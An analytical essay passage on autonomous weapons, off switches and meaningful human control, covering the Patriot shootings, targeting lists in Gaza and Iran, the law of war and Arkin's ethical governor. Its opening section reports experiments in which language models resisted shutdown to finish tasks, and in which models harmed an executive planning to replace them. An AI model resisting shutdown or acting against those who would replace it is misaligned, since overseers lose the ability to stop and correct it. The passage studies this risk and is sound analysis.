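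Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the user told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67 percent of runs when told to allow shutdown even with tasks unfinished, and in 2 percent when told to put shutdown above every other instruction.

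Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which a developer writes in advance, than when it was in the user's message. This may be why Chin gives a figure of about 90 percent for Grok 4 even with a strengthened instruction. A military system's standing orders, including how to treat a recall, would naturally go in the system prompt, so the difference deserves more study.

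Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, had already examined an earlier version of the test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They suspected that the models were unsure which of two instructions to follow. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was the request that would shut it down. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. When told in advance that it had to accept a shutdown, it complied in 84 percent. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, and that accepting it meant continuing to ask for problems, it complied every time.

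It still complied every time when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Given the same instructions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time over 500 runs each. All three complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths, too.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the test shows a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and is poor evidence that models value their own survival. They don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Even after 1,000 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in every 1,000 stop commands, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

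One reader replied that the post missed the point, because the models seem to have inferred that staying on would help with their task. Explicit instructions can block unwanted actions one at a time, but only those somebody foresaw. One of the researchers answered that a model avoiding shutdown to finish a user's task is very different from a model with a lasting goal of its own, because clear priorities can correct the first but might not correct the second.

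This difference is less reassuring for a weapon. Hamilton's imaginary drone had no wish to survive, only a task and a score, but it would still have killed its operator.

Other experiments give the worry some support. In one by the AI company Anthropic, models in a simulated company learned that an executive planned to replace them. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models took harmful action against the executive in 79 to 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately removed the milder options, and had seen nothing similar in real use. According to Chin, further training later cut the rate for one Claude model from 65 to 19 percent. Chin reports that newer Claude models are at or near zero, although they have shown other unwanted behaviour in tests. Chin also reports that Palisade tested a robot in December 2025. The robot sometimes resisted shutdown, and instructing it to allow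 shutdown reduced the resistance but did not end it.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) adds a shutdown mechanism to existing tests of programming skill, so researchers can study models doing ordinary work. It covers seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. One reason the agents gave for not complying was that they put the task first.

### From maths problems to weapons

These results have little bearing on most weapons in service. A ship's close-in gun follows fixed rules, and the software that guides a drone in the last seconds of flight was typically trained on labelled pictures to find a vehicle in a video frame. Neither was trained with rewards over a whole mission, and nothing in how they were built would lead either to represent its own off switch.

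Some experimental aircraft are closer to Hamilton's story. In 2023 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used machine-learning software to fly a modified F-16 in practice dogfights. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software, and DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. Language-model agents in command systems would more closely resemble the models that Palisade tested, because they take written orders and can operate other programs over many steps. If such an agent assigned targets to drones and resisted a stop command, it could affect all of them.

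Thorstad gives four reasons not to generalise from Palisade's experiment. The task involved no serious harm, it was a single task in a single study, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in DeepMind's tests. However, the resistance was concentrated in one model only when the models were told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs. The later experiments also weaken the objection that the evidence comes from a single study.

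More importantly, Thorstad argues against the claim that future systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe for all humanity. He doesn't expect even sceptics to deny that some of them will resist in some situations. That weaker claim is enough to make resistance a concern in weapons, because a single drone that ignores a recall can destroy a hospital.

Thorstad also makes a theoretical argument, using his dog as an analogy. The dog would rather eat a disgusting thing it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told. A machine that would otherwise prefer to keep running may likewise stop on request, either because the request is evidence that carrying on will end badly or because the machine gives weight to what people want. This is a good reply where the machine's score includes harm or human wishes. It doesn't help with Hamilton's drone, which still gets 10 points for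 the site even though the operator's refusal is evidence that the attack would be a mistake.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that training may leave open which reward a machine will pursue in a new situation. For every reward that favours shutting down in that situation, they can construct others that favour staying on, by swapping the points for being off with the points for a state the machine can keep returning to. If all these rewards are equally likely, shutdown is unlikely. Thorstad replies that they aren't equally likely, because machines learn general features of situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

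He is probably right about that, which is a problem for a weapon trained to defeat interference. It may have learned to defeat any signal that would end the mission, including a genuine recall. The designer would need to include many genuine recalls in the training and score the drone at least as well for obeying them.

Clear instructions are also harder to write for a weapon. DeepMind got full compliance with an instruction that put shutdown above everything else, but an armed force that expects forged commands would want to add "unless the enemy sent it", which brings back the uncertainty that the instruction removed. In 89 percent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance notice, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. A military agent could similarly treat its commander's order as a possible enemy trick,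 which is another reason to leave that judgement to a separate check such as a digital signature. None of these experiments mixed genuine stop commands with forged ones, and a test that did would be far more informative about weapons than more maths problems.

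## What counts as human control over an attack

Even if engineers solve all these problems, so that a drone always obeys a genuine stop command and never a forged one, somebody still has to notice that an attack is a mistake and send the command. The ammunition store example assumed that the drone's own side would do this in time with probability *r* = 0.9. Without forgeries, a drone that obeyed stop commands was worth 4.5 + 5*r* points, so the off switch added 5*r* = 4.5 points to the mission.

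But *r* depends on what the person at the switch can know and do. If the commander has a 50 percent chance of learning about the mistake, a 50 percent chance of then acting in time, and a link that works 90 percent of the time, *r* is about 0.23 and the switch adds only 1.1 points. With a perfect link, it would add 1.25 points.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American crew fired a Patriot missile at a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its display had shown the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery.

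The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also had little information to check the display against. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq.

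About ten days later, another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, written for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) reports that American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, two of them friendly aircraft. The general who commissioned the laboratory's investigation complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation", but Hawley warns against blaming them too much. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training didn't cover this. Hawley quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which concluded that such a lethal system needed better-trained crews.

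The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, added that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and this war had few. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With those numbers, a system that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time.

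The board recommended more oversight and control by operators. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* notes that, in both research and experience, people find it hard to monitor an automatic system and override it when it is wrong, so operator control has to mean more than a person watching the machine with a veto.

People with the final say can also make things worse. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses this case and the Patriot shootings to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to such accidents. Both explanations can be true, because a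 correct output is of little use if the crew can't readily understand it or has no reason to believe it.

### Meaningful human control

The Patriot crews lacked what is usually called meaningful human control, which requires people to understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to answer for it. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group has since explained this as legal decision-making and "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". The crew that fired on the Tornado could have held their fire, but they had little room for deliberation because they had only a minute to decide and the label on their screen was wrong.

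Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to make the idea more exact. They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Their version for machines has two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
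- **Tracing.** Someone can always trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who understands what it can do and accepts being answerable for it.

One way to test for tracking is to change the facts so that a system's users would no longer want an attack, and ask whether the system would still attack. The Patriot failed this test. The two allied airmen in the target were an overwhelming reason not to fire, but their presence did not change the label on the display. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. Some testers knew about the misclassifications and the crews fired, but it is hard to find one person who both understood the fault and took part in the decision.

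Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition includes an off switch. A missile with no communication link may still track its user's reasons quite well if it breaks off its attack when its camera image stops matching the target. A weapon with a stop button that always works can fail both conditions if the person holding the button doesn't know what the weapon is about to hit. The tracing condition seems too weak, however, if a single engineer who left the project years ago is enough to satisfy it.

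The American directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet it before launch, whereas "control" suggests a power that lasts into the attack. "Appropriate" also lets the level of judgment vary with the weapon. Britain's wording, "context-appropriate human involvement", is similar. In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, British campaigners welcomed the admission that there is a line to draw but complained that the policy lacked detail.

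### Automation bias

People often approve what a machine recommends, and the standard of human control is met only in name if they do so without thinking. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

Kahn and her co-authors tested both in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had either ten or seven seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadet then usually saw an opinion attributed to a human analyst or an algorithm, which was right or wrong at random, and could change the answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

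On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These rates understate the problem because they include trials in which the algorithm was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at trials with wrong advice and, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, estimated the rates at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

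They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. That conclusion needs more caution. The cadets' figure rests on 516 trials. The 236 cadets each did five easier tasks, and the algorithm gave advice in four of the nine conditions, which would produce about 524 trials with advice. So the count seems to include nearly all of those trials, even those where the algorithm's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who started with the right answer, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

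Better evidence of aversion comes from the experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a close replica of a real targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the system, especially where many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), reports no sign of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study. Comparing trust in two sources also doesn't show how many bad targets reviewers would catch. An explanation that leads them to approve more strikes is an improvement only if the extra strikes are sound.

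Other experiments are less reassuring. In the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, civilians identified targets in a simulation and then heard a robot's random opinion. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percent in both, though they were less willing to change their minds about a civilian ally than about an enemy. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that participants in an undersea threat-detection task relied on automatic cues to a reasonable degree, but the cues didn't help them detect more threats. When tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

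Soldiers don't always defer to machines. The Patriot crews had learned in training to trust their system, whereas the West Point cadets, whose education covers the responsible use of AI, seldom switched to a wrong answer when an AI advised it. But the cadets' easier pictures contained everything they needed to check the advice, while someone reviewing a target in a war may have only the machine's summary.

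### Lists of targets in Gaza and Iran

A human who approves a list of targets is in the loop, at least formally. Israel's use of such lists in Gaza is the most disputed case. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that lists buildings to attack. It also describes Lavender, which rates people by their suspected links to armed groups, and "Where's Daddy?", which is supposed to determine when a target is at a particular place.

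Much of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from anonymous intelligence sources who spoke to the magazines +972 and Local Call. Citing their investigation, Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The training data included some civil defence workers, which could have led the system to treat rescuers' habits as signs of a fighter. One source, quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, said he would spend 20 seconds on each target and served as a "rubber stamp".

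The military denies this account. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that neither tool selects targets and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, with no list of people whom soldiers may attack. It says an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides on each strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians. By its account, the rules forbid anyone to rely on a tool's output alone.

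Kahn and colleagues partly agree with the military. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military mostly describes its rules and the sources describe what people did under pressure. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, demands for large numbers of targets and fatigue could have made reviews shallow. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the tools could be a useful start if there were enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly flagged. One analyst could review everyone in about 206 hours at 20 seconds per person, but at an hour per person the work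 would take 37,000 hours, or around 18 years of full-time work. The military could settle much of the argument by publishing how long its reviews took and how many suggestions its analysts rejected, but its statement gives neither figure.

The war with Iran shows that people who are willing to veto an attack can still lack the information they need to do so. On the war's first day, 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). American forces were using the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets, and they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

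The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. Operators can redirect newer Tomahawks in flight, but they have no reason to do so when the database lists the target as military.

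Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the error was human and that software comparing satellite images might have caught it. The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry reportedly also blamed rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Both accounts can be true, because the wrong entry was years old but a faster process left people less time to question it. Former officials interviewed by O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, similarly say the systems largely worked as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

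A list of targets can also mislead a commander by leaving some out. One worry, raised in an essay in War on the Rocks, is that software narrows her options before she knows there was a choice. She can veto a bad target on her screen, but she can't compare it with a better one the system never showed her.

Approving targets in seconds doesn't meet Article 36's standard unless someone deliberated earlier and the reviewer can see that work. It also fails the tracking condition whenever the evidence on the screen is out of date. The American phrase is easier to satisfy, because the judgment could be the commander's earlier decision about how reliable the intelligence had to be.

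### An hour in a bounded area, and a swarm

A commander who activates a weapon for an hour over four square kilometres of desert approves no individual target, but she may still have more control than someone who approves targets from a list. Suppose she has watched the area all morning, knows that only enemy armour uses it, and has a weapon that attacks only objects with the heat and shape of a tank. Her reasons then determine what the weapon hits, and the attack is easy to trace to her.

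But her knowledge goes out of date. If harmless vehicles that fit the profile, such as large bulldozers, enter the area about once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 9.5 percent during the hour and 1.7 percent during ten minutes. A shorter activation can therefore provide some of the protection a veto would give, even when the enemy jams the link.

Whether this satisfies Article 36 depends on what counts as one attack, because the commander deliberated about the hour as a whole but not about each strike. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that people were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The American directive avoids this difficulty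 because it accepts a commander's judgment at activation.

A swarm makes every version of the standard harder to meet. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each proposes a target every five minutes. She gets four proposals a minute, which leaves 15 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, she can check one in three. When the drones need her approval, the other two-thirds of the attacks wait, and her superiors will soon press her to approve faster. When she has only a veto, those attacks go ahead unchecked, and adding drones increases their number because she can't check any faster.

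*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises the same problem for fighter pilots who direct accompanying drones. In the rush of combat, a pilot choosing targets from a list may not notice that the software has wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat. A swarm operator could regain some control by approving a type of target in one small area for a few minutes. She would then be doing the desert commander's job and would need to know the area as well as that commander does.

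### The complaint that the standard is too vague

The word "meaningful" doesn't specify how many seconds an officer's review must take or what an engineer must build. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) also objects that the idea of meaningful human control grew out of fears about machines roaming a battlefield unsupervised for long periods, and has little to do with how armed forces use current weapons. It proposes meaningful human command instead. But it defines meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system and intervention in its actions, which is narrower than the tracking and tracing conditions. The desert commander's weapon may satisfy both conditions even though she has no direct oversight after activation.

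Defenders can reply that the law of war already depends on words as imprecise as "meaningful". The proportionality rule forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, and lawyers and commanders have worked out its meaning through cases. Article 36 has also explained what its phrase requires. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Moyes (2016) asks for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability. These requirements don't settle hard cases, but they are enough to identify what went wrong with the Patriots.

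*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) takes a more ambitious approach and calculates a score, based on how well a state can understand, predict, override and later audit a system, and how much time it has to intervene. Override has the largest weight, 0.30, though the paper reports finding no published study that supports its particular weights. Adding up weighted scores also hides the main problem with off switches. A state that understood nothing about its weapon would lose only the points for understanding, and could still score well by having a fast, reliable stop button. The value of a veto is more like the product that made up *r*, which is zero if any factor is zero.

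Armed forces could measure much of *r* directly. Airports test X-ray screeners by inserting false images of weapons among the real bags. A targeting staff could do the same in exercises by adding known schools and friendly aircraft to its target lists and counting how many the reviewers catch when they have 20 seconds, two minutes or an hour per target.

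## Whether a machine can obey the law of war, and refuse an unlawful order

A reviewer who spots a school on a target list is applying the law of war, which governs how armed forces may fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. The rules that matter most for autonomous weapons are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding customary law.

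### What the rules require

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by its nature. A hotel becomes one only while it contributes to military action, for instance by housing troops, and only if destroying it at that moment would bring a definite military advantage. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

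Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage".

Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their target and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. This last duty is the closest the treaty comes to requiring an off switch, though armed forces lawfully use many weapons that nobody can recall, such as bullets.

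The treaty also protects fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. They include prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people whose wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they don't fight on or try to escape. Attackers must spare anyone they *should* recognise as out of the fight, so an honest mistake isn't always an excuse.

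| Rule | What a machine would have to perceive | What it would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Uniforms, weapons, types of vehicle | Whether a person in ordinary clothes is taking part in the fighting; whether a civilian object is in military use |
| Proportionality | Civilians nearby, and what the blast would reach | How much the target matters, and how much harm that justifies |
| Precaution | What has changed since launch | Whether another weapon or time would do less harm; whether to break off |
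| Surrender and wounds | Gestures, posture, dropped weapons | Whether a gesture means surrender; whether a wounded person can still fight |

Judging an act can be difficult even when perceiving it is easy. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft would look the same on camera whatever his motive, but he keeps his protection from attack if he wants to sell the weapons and loses it during the theft if he is stealing them to help the enemy.

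All these duties fall on people. The ICRC concludes that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must assess every strike it could make, over the whole area and period of its use, allowing for foreseeable changes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of such weapons, is more permissive. It argues that the legal test applies to attacks rather than weapons, so even a weapon with very limited abilities may be lawful in the right place. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, similarly argues that a commander can assess proportionality before she deploys the weapon.

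A machine can therefore obey the law without understanding it, as long as its user can predict that it won't make an unlawful strike. The less the machine can perceive and judge, the more its user has to decide beforehand.

### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, predicts in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots will never be perfectly ethical in battle but will be able to behave better than human soldiers. The most persuasive of his six reasons is that a robot need not defend itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to see whether a speeding car will stop may die if it carries a bomb, so he has a reason to shoot first. A robot can wait, because its owners lose only a machine if the car explodes.

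Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine more information faster, and to feel no fear or anger. They needn't share the human habit of making new facts fit expectations, which he thinks contributed to the Vincennes disaster. They could also report crimes by soldiers working alongside them.

His main reason no longer holds if designers make a weapon protect itself. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, point out that self-defence may help a robot avoid capture but conflicts with holding its fire to protect civilians. A weapon trained to defeat every attempt to stop it would have the same reason to shoot first as the soldier at the checkpoint.

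For evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin relies on a 2006 Army Surgeon General's survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 percent of each group thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

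The survey suggests that anger matters, and machines don't feel anger. But the answers cover attitudes and mostly lesser abuses, not how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. The troops who kick bystanders or smash furniture are those who search houses, a job that loitering munitions and air-defence guns don't do.

Arkin also cites a claim that only 15 percent of American infantrymen interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy during an engagement. Historians have questioned how the figure was obtained. If the figure is right, it counts partly against his argument, because a soldier's reluctance to kill also protects people, and a machine has no such reluctance.

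### The ethical governor

Arkin's proposal for building the law into a machine is an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons themselves. His group built a prototype for a simulated drone, which works like this:

1. The drone's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". A target counts as identified only if the perception software's confidence is above a threshold set before the mission.
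3. The governor checks a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and some from the mission's own rules. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It then checks whether a rule obliges the drone to attack. If none does, it blocks the attack.
5. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least other damage. It compares that damage with a limit that depends on the target's importance, on a scale from 1 to 5.
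6. If an option passes, the drone fires. Otherwise the governor reports which rule blocked the attack.

In one simulation, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside the permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

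The governor's designers had already chosen how much damage to allow for each level of target importance, using values they called hypothetical, and had rated the targets in the area. The governor only calculated from those limits and ratings, and did not itself decide that the convoy was worth the people in the taxi.

### Sharkey's objections

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the least harmful munition, and Sharkey notes that the US military already had software for this. If there are 200 children in a school near the target, such software might reduce the number killed to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike there at all. Sharkey thinks that only an accountable human commander, with experience and knowledge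 of the situation, should decide this.

Sharkey also argues that robots lack three things they need for distinction. Their sensors can't reliably separate civilians from fighters or recognise the wounded. Programmers have no usable definition of a civilian, because Protocol I defines one as a person who isn't a combatant. Robots also lack the common sense to understand what is happening around them. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar signals, can check whether a radar is friendly but not whether it stands on the roof of a school.

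He points out that the governor solves none of this, because it depends on other systems to supply the facts. He overstates this when he writes that the governor has no inference engine, since the prototype used a simple logic interpreter. But the interpreter could reason only about the statements it received.

The objection about sensors is now the most dated. Sharkey expected machines to achieve only limited visual discrimination, in narrow conditions, within the next fifty years. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, machines can already recognise uniforms, and some existing platforms can recognise gestures of surrender, such as raised hands.

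Recognising surrender takes more than recognising a gesture. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests that a weapon might identify enemy troops by looking for human-sized heat sources within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection. A soldier who had just dropped his rifle at his feet would still match. The meaning of a signal also depends on context. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate.

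Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the burden is on the surrendering soldier, because the law protects only those who express their surrender clearly. This partly answers the objection, but a soldier can only be expected to make his surrender clear to a reasonable opponent, not to a particular sensor.

### Compared with whom?

Soldiers make mistakes too. Lin and colleagues imagine a girl chasing a ball towards a robot in a building known to harbour terrorists. The robot might shoot her, but so might a frightened soldier, and they see no reason to demand perfection from the machine. This is a fair reply if a soldier would otherwise do the job. But soldiers don't all make the same mistakes, whereas a software fault affects every copy of the robot, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit it repeatedly.

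*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares an autonomous weapon with a bomb. In its example, an enemy headquarters usually has five to ten civilian staff inside and is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed quadcopter would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops and telephones for weapons. On this account, the law requires the attacker to choose the quadcopter because it does less harm.

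One objection is that the quadcopter targets the cleaners, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. The article answers that the commander is attacking the headquarters in both cases, which treats the whole mission as one attack. The ICRC instead treats it as a new attack each time the weapon selects and strikes a target. It also considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon when civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. By the same reasoning, using the quadcopter would be illegal, which is an uncomfortable result because it would kill fewer civilians than the bomb.

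But the example also neglects surrender. The attacker expects the quadcopter to identify the soldiers inside by their uniforms and kill them all. Unlike a bomb, it has to find them one by one, so some will have time to drop their weapons and raise their hands. The article applies a stricter standard to infantry who can see that an enemy is wounded than to pilots who can't, and a quadcopter in the doorway is much more like the infantry.

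### A wounded fighter beside a truck

Suppose an armed drone finds a man in enemy uniform lying beside a pickup truck of a common civilian model. He has blood on his leg and a rifle within reach.

Software can compute some of the answers. It can check the drone's position and the time against the mission's limits, match the man's jacket to a uniform, and estimate what a warhead would hit. It can also record whether he has touched the rifle in the last minute.

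It is harder to determine whether he is out of the fight. A wound gives him legal protection only if it leaves him unable to defend himself. He may be unconscious or lying flat to take aim. If he crawls towards the truck, he could be looking for a bandage or another weapon.

The truck's status may also depend on facts the drone can't detect. If fighters have requisitioned it to carry troops to the front, it is a military objective only while they use it that way. If it belongs to a farmer who stopped to help, it is civilian. In case of doubt, Protocol I presumes it is civilian.

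A designer can avoid most of these questions by making the drone's rules stricter than the law, so that it never attacks a person who is lying down or a civilian model of vehicle. The law of war hardly ever requires an attack, so a drone can almost always spare a lawful target without breaking the law. The military disadvantage is that enemy fighters will learn to avoid attack by lying down beside cars. If the designer relaxes the rules to prevent this, the drone will again need judgement.

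A confidence threshold like the governor's doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Suppose the software decides whether soldiers can still fight, and is right 90 percent of the time both for those who can and for those who can't. At the start of a battle, 95 of the 100 soldiers in view can fight. The software marks 86 as targets on average, and only 0.6 percent of these are people it should spare. After the first strike, only 30 can still fight. The software now marks 34 as targets on average, and seven of them, or about one in five, are people it should spare. The software is as accurate as before, but somebody needs to notice that most of the soldiers in view can no longer fight.

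Proportionality raises the same difficulty. If the man is still fighting and a child is asleep in the truck, software might estimate the chance that a small warhead would kill the child. But it has no way to measure how much risk to her is justified by stopping one wounded rifleman.

### Should a weapon be able to refuse?

Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. The best-known case is Kafr Qasim, where Israeli border police shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers in October 1956 for breaking a curfew they didn't know about. The court that convicted several of the policemen wrote that a black flag flies over a manifestly unlawful order. Some other officers with the same orders had not fired.

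When a machine refuses an order, it is following a rule that somebody installed earlier. Sharkey gives the example of a care-home owner who turns down the heating to save money, until the law forces him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because people made the moral decision.

A weapon with such rules could still prevent terrible mistakes. Lin and colleagues describe a commander who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors detect many children inside, and its rules block the attack. If the commander didn't know about the children, the refusal alerts her to them. It also protects the children if she knew and didn't care.

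In the ammunition store example, suppose such checks block 60 percent of mistaken attacks but also 10 percent of sound ones, and nobody forges stop commands. If the commander's chance of stopping a mistaken attack, *r*, is 23 percent, as calculated earlier, the checks raise the value of the mission from 5.6 points to 7.0. If her chance is 90 percent, they lower it from 9 to 8.35, because most of the attacks they block are sound. With these numbers, the checks help only when *r* is below about 0.68, so a machine that can refuse is most useful where a stop command is least likely to arrive in time.

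People may be able to talk a machine out of refusing. In *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* (Scientific American, 2017), Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz describe a small robot that goes through a checklist before obeying, including whether it can do the task, whether the person is entitled to ask, and whether the action would break a rule or cause needless damage. When told to walk off the edge of a table, the robot refused because it was unsafe. It obeyed after the person promised to catch it, although it could not check the promise. Similarly, an officer could tell a weapon that the children in a house had left, and the weapon might attack without being able to check.

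An enemy could also exploit the rules by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. That would be illegal, but it might work.

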